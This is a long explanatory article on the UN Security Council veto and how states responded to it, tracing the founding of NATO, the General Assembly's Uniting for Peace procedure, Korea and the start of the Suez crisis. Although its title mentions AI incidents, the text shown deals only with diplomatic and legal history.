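# International bodies formed when a veto blocks the UN Security Council, and what they mean for AI incidents

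## What a veto blocks, and what states may still do

Members of the United Nations (UN) have given its fifteen-member Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. Five of the Council's members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and any one of them can veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. When a veto stops the Council, states often continue their efforts through the UN General Assembly, alliances, courts, or groups they form for the purpose.

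On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed a US draft resolution on Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony. Morocco annexed the territory in 1975 against the resistance of the Polisario Front, which represents the indigenous Sahrawi people. The draft would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission there on 30 April 2027, replaced it with a political mission and endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, later described the draft as a one-year extension of the mission (Le Site Info, *Sahara marocain*, 2026). Eleven members voted for the US draft. Russia then proposed a plain one-year renewal, which won three votes. The mission's mandate expired at midnight the next day, after 35 years, and its staff began an orderly withdrawal (allAfrica, *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace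 Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, 2026).

The mission closed because the Council had given it an expiry date and a veto blocked its renewal. Most missions and expert panels have an expiry date, so a veto is enough to end them. Russia and China ended a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran in this way on 17 September 2026, although 11 members wanted to extend it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) quotes the British ambassador's view that the sanctions themselves remained fully in force; Russia and China hold that they lapsed in October 2025. A measure with no end date generally stays in force until the Council votes to lift it, and a single permanent member can block that decision too.

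### The Council's powers and its voting rule

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. To use this authority, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It can call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, while it deliberates (Article 40). It can order measures short of force, such as trade embargoes, cuts in transport and communications, or a break in diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it judges those inadequate, it can turn to military action (Article 42). In practice, this means authorising willing states to fight, because governments never supplied the standing forces that the Charter's drafters had planned.

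These powers are unusually far-reaching because a Council decision binds even a government that voted against it or had no seat on the Council, and under Article 103 it prevails over that government's other treaty obligations.

This reach is also why the veto exists. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on it at Yalta in February 1945, and smaller states opposed it at the San Francisco conference later that year as a breach of sovereign equality. The sponsoring governments replied that the permanent members could not be expected to take on so serious a duty because of a decision they had not agreed to, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by Security Council Report, a non-profit organisation that follows the Council's work. The Charter is nearly impossible to amend on this point because Article 108 requires two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent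 members, to ratify any change.

Under Article 27, a substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. (Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and the threshold was seven.) The article requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains. By a convention set out in the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the resolution would otherwise have passed. The US vote against Russia's text on Western Sahara was not a veto, because the text was six votes short of the threshold. A veto blocks a resolution however many other members support it. When the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza in September 2025, the other 14 members had all backed it, as TRT World's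 *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'* reported. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them.

Article 27 also requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but governments seldom comply. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's count of 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina invoked the rule in June 1960, when it did not take part in a vote on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. Hardly any member has invoked it since. Russia did not abstain in 2014 or 2022, when it vetoed draft resolutions about its own actions in Ukraine.

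Some lawyers think the duty still binds. Akira Kato, whom Security Council Report quotes, finds no tacit agreement among states to end it. In a Council debate in November 2025, nine delegations from outside the Council, some speaking for groups of states, called for members to respect the duty, but no Council member joined them. The duty is also hard to apply, because it can be unclear what makes a state a "party", whether a matter is a "dispute" or merely a "situation", and which chapter of the Charter a resolution falls under when its drafters deliberately left that vague. Even a full revival would have limited effect, because the duty covers only peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). A permanent member could still lawfully veto sanctions or force against itself under Chapter VII.

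### Vetoes cast, and vetoes expected

The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes, which blocked 265 proposals. It is the latest full count, dated 7 April 2026, and appears on the website that updates a standard handbook on Council procedure.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | On UN membership applications | On peace and security | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
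| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 51 | 105 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 87 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The later vetoes on Iran and Western Sahara bring Russia's total to at least 158 and China's to at least 23. These totals exaggerate Russia's lead, since about a third of its vetoes kept applicants out of the UN, sometimes the same applicant repeatedly. The United States cast its first veto only in 1970. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

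Permanent members have used the veto more often in recent years, blocking 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. Of the 58 draft resolutions vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 19 concerned the Middle East and the Palestinian question and 18 concerned Syria, according to *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025). The United States cast most of the vetoes on the Palestinian question, and Russia vetoed all 18 drafts on Syria.

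These figures exclude the anticipated veto, which diplomats also call the "hidden" or "pocket" veto. A government that expects a permanent member to vote no may never put its draft to a vote, or may weaken it until that member stops objecting. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases where an explicit or implied threat prevented meaningful action. Nobody knows how common this is. A written record exists only if someone circulates a draft as a Council document, and sponsors mostly do that when they expect to win. Threats can be implicit, and the state that made one may later deny it. The count of formal vetoes is therefore a lower bound on how often a permanent member has stopped the Council.

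Members also obstruct the Council's work outside its votes. By September 2026 they had still not agreed on who should chair the Council's subsidiary bodies, so the Iran sanctions committee could not work. Diplomats told The National that in April China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel. The panel had not resumed work when the two governments vetoed its extension.

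### What remains lawful without the Council

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it (Article 10). Articles 11 and 14 extend this to peace and security and to the peaceful adjustment of situations that could harm relations between states, and Article 13 provides for studies. The text of Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but in practice the two bodies now often take up the same crisis at once. The Assembly also has a special procedure for when the Council is deadlocked, set out in the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950.

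Since April 2022 the Assembly has also met within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session on the same situation is already under way. It debated the Iran veto on 1 October 2026 (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026) and the Western Sahara veto on 10 November. The American, French, British and EU representatives expressed regret at the November meeting, but the mission was already preparing to leave. These meetings make a permanent member's reasons public, but Security Council Report judges that they have not made vetoes rarer.

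States may use force in self-defence without the Council's approval. Article 51 preserves the right of a state that suffers an armed attack to defend itself, and the right of other states to help it, which is called collective self-defence. The defenders must report their actions to the Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. If a veto blocks those measures, the right continues. NATO's collective defence is based on this article. The right applies only after an armed attack, and most sabotage, espionage and economic harm do not amount to one.

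Regional organisations may settle local disputes under Article 52, but Article 53 forbids them to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, so a veto can block that action too. Governments have disagreed over what counts as enforcement. When the Organization of American States imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union wanted the Council to approve them formally, which would have implied that they needed approval, but the Council only took note of them. Regional bodies have since imposed economic sanctions without seeking authorisation. Most lawyers still consider unauthorised military action unlawful against a state that has neither consented nor attacked anyone.

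Willing states can also make a treaty that founds an organisation or a court, or that binds them to common rules on exports. No permanent member has a say in the treaty unless those states give it one.

A government acting alone may also expel diplomats, stop aid, refuse visas or end trade privileges that it never promised to keep. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Retorsion requires no prior wrong by the other side and no finding by anyone. If a treaty does promise the privilege, as World Trade Organization rules promise members equal tariff treatment, a government that withdraws it must find an exception in the treaty or justify the withdrawal as a countermeasure.

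A countermeasure is a peaceful but otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. The other state must actually have broken an obligation. Before acting, the injured state must normally call on it to comply and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it must end once the other side complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. One dispute over a countermeasure went to arbitration in 1978. France had stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded with an order against certain French flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted that response as proportionate.

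That case involved one injured state and one wrongdoer. The law is much less settled on whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. The Commission left that question open, and it matters a great deal for coalitions because most of their members are usually uninjured. A state that takes countermeasures based on mistaken facts commits a wrong of its own, so attribution, an official finding of who caused an incident, is valuable before anyone acts.

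Only the Council can bind every UN member. A treaty binds only its parties, and an Assembly recommendation on peace and security binds nobody. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 26 January 2026 that no other organisation, and no "ad-hoc coalition", has the legal power to make every government obey its decisions on peace and security. He added that only the Council can authorise the use of force. That is correct, but states need no authorisation for self-defence. IANS's *India concerned over emergence of 'parallel' platforms to UN* took his unnamed target to be the Board of Peace, which US President Donald Trump had created as part of his plan for Gaza.

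A coalition's rules can affect states that are not legally bound by them. Its members decide what they sell, whose money their banks hold and whom their police arrest. How much those decisions hurt an outside state depends on how much it needs from the members.

### Four kinds of body

The bodies that states have built on these foundations fall roughly into four kinds, with some overlap.

Assembly organs are bodies that the General Assembly creates by vote. They carry the UN's name, and no permanent member can veto them, but they can work inside a country only if its government lets them in.

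Alliances are based on a treaty and, where they promise military help, on Article 51. Their members agree in advance whom they will defend, and can plan and train together for years before a crisis. A state outside the alliance has no claim to that help.

Clubs and ad hoc coalitions require less of their members. A club, such as a group of supplier states that agree on which goods to control, meets regularly and often has no treaty. An ad hoc coalition forms to address one problem and may dissolve when that problem ends. In both, each government uses its own national law to carry out what the group agrees, so the group can start quickly and a member can leave almost as quickly.

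Investigative and judicial bodies establish facts and responsibility. The Assembly set one up in December 2016 to preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, created a register of war damage in Ukraine in May 2023 after the Assembly recommended one. Such bodies can collect testimony and keep evidence for later trials, and those that are courts can also give judgment. They depend on governments to make arrests and to provide the money for any damages.

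## 1946 to 1949: Soviet vetoes and the founding of NATO

The Soviet Union cast the Council's first veto on 16 February 1946, against a draft resolution on the withdrawal of British and French troops from Syria and Lebanon, because its delegate thought the wording too weak. Britain and France promised to comply with the draft anyway, so the veto changed little. Later vetoes had more effect. Soviet delegates blocked drafts on the fighting along Greece's northern border and kept Ireland, Italy and Portugal out of the UN. In May 1948 they stopped the Council from appointing a subcommittee to hear evidence on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. That November, British cinemas showed a Movietone News item on the latest veto, *Russia's 28th Veto* (1948).

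The Western members seldom needed to use their vetoes. A draft resolution then required seven votes to pass, and they could usually block it by withholding their support.

### From complaint to treaty

On 18 September 1947, Louis St Laurent, Canada's secretary of state for external affairs, warned the UN General Assembly that continued abuse of the veto might destroy the UN, because nobody would still believe the Security Council could act in time (*Eighty-third Plenary Meeting*, 1947). He wanted to try reform first, and said the permanent members could voluntarily give up obstructive practices, agree on rules for using the veto, or amend the Charter. He also supported a US proposal to give the Assembly more to do.

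If all this failed, St Laurent said, nations might seek "greater safety in an association of democratic and peace-loving States" whose members would accept more specific obligations in return for more security. He called this outcome most undesirable, but thought it would have to come if the Council did not change. He also argued that the Charter allowed this, because it was a "floor under, rather than a ceiling over" what members owed one another. A group of them could promise more than it required, provided they respected its principles.

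The Rio Treaty, which Chile's delegate had praised earlier in the same meeting, already provided a model. In it, the American republics had agreed that month to help one another against armed attack. US officials had the treaty in mind when Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, approached them about the defence of Western Europe. In recollections published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, one of those officials says the United States suggested that Britain, France and the Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) make one collective arrangement on the Rio pattern instead of separate two-country alliances, and that Bevin accepted.

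Communists took power in Prague in February 1948. The five governments began formal negotiations on 4 March and signed the Brussels Treaty on 17 March. Article IV of this *Treaty of Economic, Social and Cultural Collaboration and Collective Self-Defence* (1948) required the parties to give all the military and other aid in their power to any party that suffered an armed attack in Europe. Article V repeated the requirements in Article 51 of the Charter to report defensive measures to the Security Council and to end them once the Council had acted. Article VII created a Consultative Council, which any party could summon at once.

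The text of the Brussels Treaty names only Germany as a possible aggressor. Lanigan's *Brussels, treaty of* describes a second, veiled purpose, which was to show that West Europeans would cooperate with each other, so that Congress would more readily accept an American commitment.

Congress moved quickly. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, worked with a Democratic administration that seemed likely to lose the November election. The committee held closed hearings on 11, 12 and 19 May. Members discussed the Brussels Treaty, military aid to Western Europe and limits on the veto in the same sessions. The committee published the transcripts 25 years later (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1973).

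On 11 June 1948 the US Senate adopted Resolution 239, the Vandenberg Resolution, by 64 votes to 4 (US Senate, 1948). The resolution advised the president and was not binding. In clause 1 the senators asked for a voluntary agreement to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members. They did not ask to remove it from sanctions or military action, where the United States had as much reason as the Soviet Union to keep it. In clauses 2 and 3 they supported "regional and other collective arrangements" for self-defence and American association with them, provided the partners practised "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". In clause 4 they warned that the United States would use its rights under Article 51 if an armed attack affected its security. The last two clauses covered armed forces for the UN, arms control and, if necessary, a conference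 to review the Charter.

The permanent members never made the agreement that clause 1 called for. Clauses 2 to 4 gave the administration the political backing it needed, and in July it opened talks in Washington with Canada and the Brussels powers.

### Berlin and the veto of October 1948

By then Berlin was under blockade. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each occupied a sector of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. On 24 June Soviet forces cut the remaining land and water routes from the western zones, and the Western powers began to supply their sectors by air. The Soviet government said its restrictions protected its zone's economy from a new West German currency. Philip Jessup, the US delegate, answered that the restrictions had begun in January, months before the western mark reached Berlin on 24 June.

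The three Western governments took the Berlin dispute to the Security Council on 29 September. The Soviet government replied on 3 October that the Council had no right to deal with it, since the Potsdam Agreement of 1945 left German questions to the four powers' foreign ministers. According to notes published with a telegram from the Soviet Delegation in Paris (1948), the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, told Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Vyshinsky to vote against putting Berlin on the agenda. The veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda, so his vote could not keep Berlin off it.

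Argentina, Belgium, Canada, China, Colombia and Syria, six Council members with no part in the occupation, then drafted a compromise under the Council's president, Juan Bramuglia of Argentina. Under its terms, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Seventy-Second Meeting* (1948), all sides would lift the restrictions they had imposed since 1 March on the day the four governments received the resolution. The four military governors would meet the same day to arrange for the Soviet zone's mark to become Berlin's only currency, and finish by 20 November. The foreign ministers would take up Germany as a whole within ten days of that.

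Vyshinsky objected to the timing. In a directive of 30 August, the four governments had agreed to lift the restrictions and introduce the Soviet-zone mark simultaneously. He said, correctly, that the draft required the Soviet Union to lift its restrictions immediately in exchange for only the opening of a negotiation. Jessup replied that the directive had depended on an agreement that the military governors never reached. He also said that Moscow could have the currency, guarantees against speculation and a foreign ministers' meeting if it ended the blockade first. Both sides would accept much the same settlement, but neither would give up its leverage first.

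On 25 October nine members voted for the draft. The Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine voted against it, and Bramuglia declared it vetoed.

The Western powers did not hurry to make another move at the UN. British officials expected the dispute to reach the General Assembly eventually but saw drawbacks in taking it there, according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Berlin Issue May Be Rested For Some Days*, a news agency report from that week. The airlift kept West Berlin supplied through the winter. Jessup and the Soviet delegate Yakov Malik negotiated privately in New York, and the blockade ended on 12 May 1949. The UN gave the two men a place to meet, but the Council's resolution played no part in the outcome.

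### What the allies promised each other

Twelve governments signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on 4 April 1949, five weeks before the blockade ended. They were the five Brussels powers and Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, Norway, Portugal and the United States. The US Senate approved the treaty in July by 82 votes to 13. *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) has fourteen articles, and four of them matter most here.

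Article 4 covers the period before any attack. The parties must consult whenever one of them believes that the territory, independence or security of any member is under threat. They need not agree that the threat is real or take any action afterwards.

Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". This is looser than the Brussels promise of all the aid in a party's power, because each ally decides what kind of help to give. Lord Ismay, in *The North Atlantic Treaty*, a history he wrote as NATO's first secretary general, quotes Vandenberg's assurance to the Senate that allies would do their part "by constitutional process", which left Congress a say in whether to go to war. Article 5 did not cover attacks on members'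 colonies in Asia or most of Africa, but it did cover attacks on French Algeria.

The allies accepted the same duties towards the Security Council as the Brussels powers. These duties formally gave the Council final authority, but Britain, France and the United States could veto any resolution ordering the allies to stop, just as the Soviet Union had vetoed a resolution on Berlin.

The parties declare in Article 7 that the treaty does not affect their Charter obligations or the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. Article 9 creates a council of all the members, which must be able to meet promptly at any time and must set up a defence committee immediately. The foreign ministers discussed these bodies two days before the signing. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Conference of Foreign Ministers at Washington* (1949), Bevin wanted governments to be free to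 send someone other than their foreign ministers, because he did not want to be permanently away from home. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, expected the defence committee to advise the council and the council to advise governments, with neither giving orders.

Ismay writes that by the end of 1950, sooner than the drafters expected, member states had agreed to place forces under international commanders with international staffs. They did so under Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, in which they had promised to build up their capacity to resist attack together. He argues that a promise to stand together deters nobody unless armed strength backs it.

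### Why the drafters chose Article 51

The Charter offered two possible legal bases for such a treaty, Chapter VIII on regional arrangements and Article 51 on collective self-defence. The Soviet Union could have vetoed enforcement action under Chapter VIII but not self-defence under Article 51, so only Article 51 was useful for an alliance against a permanent member.

The allies' geography supported the same conclusion, since they stretched from Italy to the Pacific coast of Canada. Ismay recalls that Vandenberg had argued at the San Francisco conference for the right of nations with common interests to band together even if they did not share a region. Two of the North Atlantic allies, Italy and Portugal, did not belong to the UN.

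The Soviet government had settled on its objection to the North Atlantic Treaty before the signatories released the text in March 1949. On 15 January, the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent his superior an outline for a public statement, *Plan of the article about the Atlantic Treaty* (Gromyko, 1949). He wrote that the statement's main task was to expose the pact as aggressive and incompatible with the UN Charter. The Soviet government made its full case on 31 March in its *Memorandum of the Government of the USSR concerning the North Atlantic Treaty* (1949).

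The Soviet lawyers rejected both possible legal bases for the pact. They argued that it could not be a regional arrangement, because its members lay in two hemispheres and two of them, Italy and Portugal, were outside the UN. (The Soviet Union had vetoed both countries' applications.) Even if it were one, they said, the allies were planning to use force without the Council's authorisation, which Article 53 forbids. Nor could the allies rely on Article 51, because that right arises only after an armed attack and nobody was threatening them. The memorandum also included a political argument, that the treaty must be directed against the Soviet Union because it left out no other great power that had fought Hitler. On this view Britain had also broken its 1942 treaty with Moscow, and France its 1944 treaty, since each had promised to join no coalition against the other party.

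The Western governments replied within days. Warren Austin, the US ambassador to the UN, said that enforcement action requires the Council's authorisation but self-defence does not (Austin, 1949, *Reply Ambassador Austin*). In a joint statement on 2 April, the twelve foreign ministers noted that Moscow had made the same charges in January, before the pact's text existed, and said that the pact was directed against no nation, "only against armed aggression". Ten days later, the British Foreign Office (1949) used the same reasoning to deny any breach of the 1942 treaty, and also complained about Soviet conduct in Germany.

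The Western side had the better legal argument. Article 51 limits when a state may fight, but it does not forbid states to decide in advance whom they will help, or to train for it. The Soviet government accepted this in 1955, when it founded the Warsaw Pact with its allies and cited Article 51 as the basis. But the Soviet government was right that the North Atlantic treaty was aimed at it, and the ministers' statement, though accurate about the treaty's wording, was evasive about this purpose. *The North Atlantic Pact*, a legal article on the treaty, states that none of the parties feared an attack by another and that all of them were thinking of the Soviet Union.

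### Twelve members, twelve vetoes

The allies escaped the Soviet veto by founding NATO, but they gave every NATO member a veto of its own. All decisions need consensus, in every committee as well as in the main council, and NATO says that it takes no votes. The allies developed this rule through practice. The treaty sets no general voting rule and requires unanimity only for inviting new members, under Article 10. The NATO Defense College, the alliance's own academy, notes that the consensus principle appears nowhere in the treaty.

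The Congressional Research Service (2003) distinguishes consensus from unanimity, which would require each government to vote yes. Under consensus, a government with doubts can stay silent. NATO often uses what it calls the silence procedure, in which officials circulate a proposal with a deadline and it passes unless someone objects in time (*To Protect the Pledge*). At the ministers' meeting of 2 April 1949, Acheson similarly asked whether anyone objected to the text of the treaty, heard nothing, and took it as approved.

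Any ally can therefore block action by NATO as a whole, but the others can still help a victim of attack. This help is the treaty's most important promise, and it does not depend on a collective decision, because each ally owes it "individually and in concert".

Any of NATO's twelve members could block a decision, whereas only five states could do so in the Council. The alliance still worked because the Soviet Union, the state the others wanted to restrain, had a veto in the Council but no seat in NATO. NATO's members feared the Soviet Union more than they distrusted each other, which gave them a reason to settle smaller quarrels. At the same meeting, Denmark's foreign minister, Gustav Rasmussen, doubted that all twelve countries should answer a Soviet protest that only seven had received. His colleagues argued with him, and all twelve backed the joint statement. Agreement was harder on questions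 that did not involve the common adversary. After a dispute over Iraq in 2003, some US senators proposed abolishing the consensus rule (Atlantic Council, 2024), but the allies kept it.

### Did the veto create NATO?

Good evidence from the time supports the view that NATO was a product of the blocked Council. St Laurent presented a new association as the remedy for a Council "frozen in futility", and the senators addressed both the veto and collective defence in one resolution.

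The order of events fits this account less well. The five Brussels powers signed the Brussels Treaty less than a month after the communists took over in Prague, and more than two months before the Soviet vetoes on Czechoslovakia. The Berlin veto came after the Vandenberg Resolution and after the Washington talks had begun. Governments had seen enough earlier vetoes to expect these, so they didn't need to wait for them. But the Council had already been deadlocked without anyone forming an Atlantic alliance, and the main change between St Laurent's speech and the North Atlantic Treaty was in Soviet behaviour in Czechoslovakia and Germany.

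Without a veto, the Council could have ordered the Soviet Union to lift the blockade, but Moscow could have ignored the order. The UN had no troops of its own, so willing governments would have had to do the fighting, most of them the same ones that signed the treaty. Even with a legal mandate from the Council, they would have needed American forces and a shared plan to fight a war against the Soviet Union or deter one.

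*The American Origins of NATO* (Foot, 1984) argues that the perceived Soviet challenge was a necessary condition for American membership but does not adequately explain it. Washington also wanted Western Europe to recover, cooperate and carry part of its own defence, which is why the Senate insisted on self-help. European governments wanted a lasting American commitment to protect them against Moscow and make a reviving Germany less alarming. Ismay counted the end of America's peacetime isolation from Europe among the treaty's main results.

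The veto most clearly influenced the alliance's design. Because of it, the drafters could not use the Charter's regional chapter and relied on Article 51 instead. The veto also gave them a way to justify the alliance publicly without abandoning the UN. Western governments would very probably have wanted an alliance in 1949 even with a working Council, though they might have found it harder to persuade the US Senate.

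### Beyond the alliance's reach

The treaty bound the twelve states that signed it but gave them no authority over the Soviet Union, which kept its Council seat and its veto. The allies could threaten to respond to an attack on themselves, but they could not order Soviet troops out of a country or send inspectors into a Soviet factory. Their first major use of force without such an attack or a Council mandate came in 1999, over Kosovo.

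The treaty came into force on 24 August 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan, without announcing it. The Americans found out because an Air Force plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September.

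## 1947 to 1964: The General Assembly acts when the Council cannot

Before Western governments had an alliance, they tried to move some of their disputes with the Soviet Union from the Security Council to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union had no veto there, and in late 1947 it could usually count on only six of the 57 votes.

### Greece and the "Little Assembly"

In December 1946 Greece complained to the Council that Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia were supporting communist guerrillas in the Greek civil war. The Council sent investigators, most of whom found the complaint justified, but Soviet vetoes blocked any follow-up. The Soviet Union also vetoed a US draft resolution that would have asked the Assembly for recommendations. Governments then read Article 12 of the Charter as barring the Assembly from making recommendations on any dispute on the Council's agenda. So on 15 September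 1947 the Council removed the Greek complaint from its agenda, a procedural decision that no member could veto.

Five weeks later the Assembly voted by 40 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to create a Special Committee on the Balkans, according to UNU-CPR's *United Nations Special Committee on the Balkans (1947-1952)* (2024). (UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, wrote a handbook of such cases for the Assembly's president.) In the founding resolution, *Threats to the political independence and territorial integrity of Greece* (1947), the Assembly advised the four governments to restore diplomatic relations, agree on rules for their frontiers and deal with the refugees. The committee was to help them do this and report on whether they did. Nine countries sent delegates to its headquarters in Salonika. Poland and the Soviet Union refused to take their seats, which the Assembly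 held open for them.

Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia refused to cooperate, so the observers worked from the Greek side of the border. They still gathered enough evidence for the committee to report unanimously that the guerrillas were receiving large-scale aid from all three countries, with the knowledge of their governments. New Zealand's delegate thought the observers' presence had also reduced the interference, which is plausible but hard to test. The guerrillas lost in 1949. By then the United States had armed the Greek army, and Yugoslavia had broken with Stalin and closed its border.

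The Assembly met only from mid-September to mid-December, and the other body created in 1947 was meant to work during the rest of the year. George Marshall, the US secretary of state, proposed a committee of all the members, and the Assembly set it up in November as the Interim Committee. Governments limited its powers. It could study questions of peace and security and advise on whether to call a special session, but it needed a two-thirds majority to start an inquiry. Argentina's delegate, José Arce, who called the result "a very little Assembly indeed", had wanted a simple majority to be enough.

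The Soviet bloc considered the committee illegal and boycotted it from its first meeting on 5 January 1948. *Soviet Bloc Boycotts United Nations Little Assembly* (1948), a captioned photograph in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, shows the vacant Soviet and Ukrainian seats.

The committee's most important decision concerned Korea, which the Soviet Union and the United States had divided into two occupation zones. The Assembly had sent a commission to oversee elections throughout the country, but the Soviet authorities would not let it into the north. In February 1948 the Interim Committee advised the commission to go ahead with elections wherever it had access, which meant only the south. Rival governments emerged in the south and north later that year. The committee last met in 1961.

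### Korea and the empty Soviet chair

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Security Council since January, because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat instead of the communist government in Beijing. With no Soviet delegate present, the Council declared the invasion a breach of the peace that same day. On 27 June it recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack, and on 7 July it asked them to put their troops under an American-led command. Moscow argued that these resolutions were void without its concurring vote, but most governments treated the absence like an abstention.

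The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, returned on 1 August, when it was his country's turn to preside over the Council. On 6 September he vetoed a US draft condemning North Korea's continued defiance.

The Americans could not expect the Soviet Union to make the same mistake again. Later in September Dean Acheson, Marshall's successor, asked the Assembly to prepare for the next deadlock. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Unión pro paz* (2008) lists Canada, France, the Philippines, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay as sponsors of the main draft. The Assembly adopted it on 3 November 1950 as Resolution 377, "Uniting for Peace", by 52 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions. Delegates had begun debating it on 9 October, ten days before Chinese troops crossed into Korea in force, although the United Nations University's *The World Needs an Assembly, Not a Board, of Peace*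 presents the resolution as an answer to a standoff over Chinese intervention there.

### How Uniting for Peace works

The Assembly can use the procedure only if two conditions are met. There must appear to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council must have failed to deal with it "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". Most lawyers think a threatened veto meets the second condition, although UNU-CPR's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) cites some who insist on an actual one. Even when both conditions are met, someone must request a session.

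The Council or a majority of UN members may request an emergency special session of the General Assembly. The Council's vote on the request is procedural, so the permanent member that caused the deadlock cannot veto it.

If the Assembly is not already sitting, it must meet in emergency special session within 24 hours of the request. The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) changed several rules of procedure to make this possible. The Secretary-General must give members at least 12 hours' notice, and all members meet to consider the question without first sending it to a committee. The head of the delegation that presided over the previous session chairs this one, so the Assembly does not elect a new president.

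Once it meets, the Assembly may recommend "collective measures". These can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not if there is only a threat. A recommendation needs a two-thirds majority, and member states are not obliged to follow it. The Soviet Union objected that Article 11 of the Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question on which "action" is necessary to the Council, so the Assembly could discuss a war but not organise a response to it.

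The sponsors also wanted the Assembly to have observers and troops to call on. They created a Peace Observation Commission of 14 countries, including all five permanent members, to report from areas of tension. Sending it required a two-thirds vote and the consent of the country concerned. A Collective Measures Committee, also of 14 countries but without the Soviet Union, was to study how members could act together. Members were to train units within their own armed forces that could serve the UN at short notice.

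Little came of these plans. Few governments set troops aside, and the Peace Observation Commission's main task was to take over the border watch in Greece after the Balkans Committee closed. Governments still use one part, the quick route to an Assembly meeting.

The Assembly was already in session when it first used the resolution, so it did not need an emergency session. Chinese troops were driving the UN command down the Korean peninsula, and on 30 November 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution calling on them to withdraw. On 1 February 1951 the Assembly found in Resolution 498 that China had engaged in aggression, and called on all states to assist the UN action in Korea. Security Council Report describes this as the only time the Assembly has recommended force through Uniting for Peace. Lawyers disagree about how much the Assembly's recommendation added, since the Council had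 already recommended military help for South Korea in June 1950.

On 18 May 1951, on the advice of members of the Collective Measures Committee, the Assembly also recommended an embargo on arms, petroleum, atomic materials and other strategic goods for China and North Korea. Each government decided which of its exports fell under the embargo and reported its actions to the committee. This was the UN's first sanctions programme. The Soviet bloc took no part, so China could keep buying from its main ally. From 1952 China also bought rubber from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which was not yet a UN member.

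### Suez

Britain and France had sponsored Uniting for Peace, and in 1956 they became the first governments to face an emergency special session. On 26 July Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which British and French investors held most of the shares. The two governments secretly planned an attack with Israel, which invaded Egypt on 29 October. The next day Britain and France told both sides to pull back from the canal and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused, and on 31 October Britain and France began bombing.

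On 30 October 1956, Britain and France vetoed a US draft resolution calling on Israel to withdraw, and then a similar Soviet one. These were Britain's first vetoes. The Council then voted 7 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to call an emergency session of the Assembly, according to UNU-CPR's *1st emergency special session* (2024). The Assembly met on 1 November and called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of all forces behind the armistice lines early the next morning. The vote was 64 to 5, with only Australia and New Zealand joining Britain, France and Israel in opposition.

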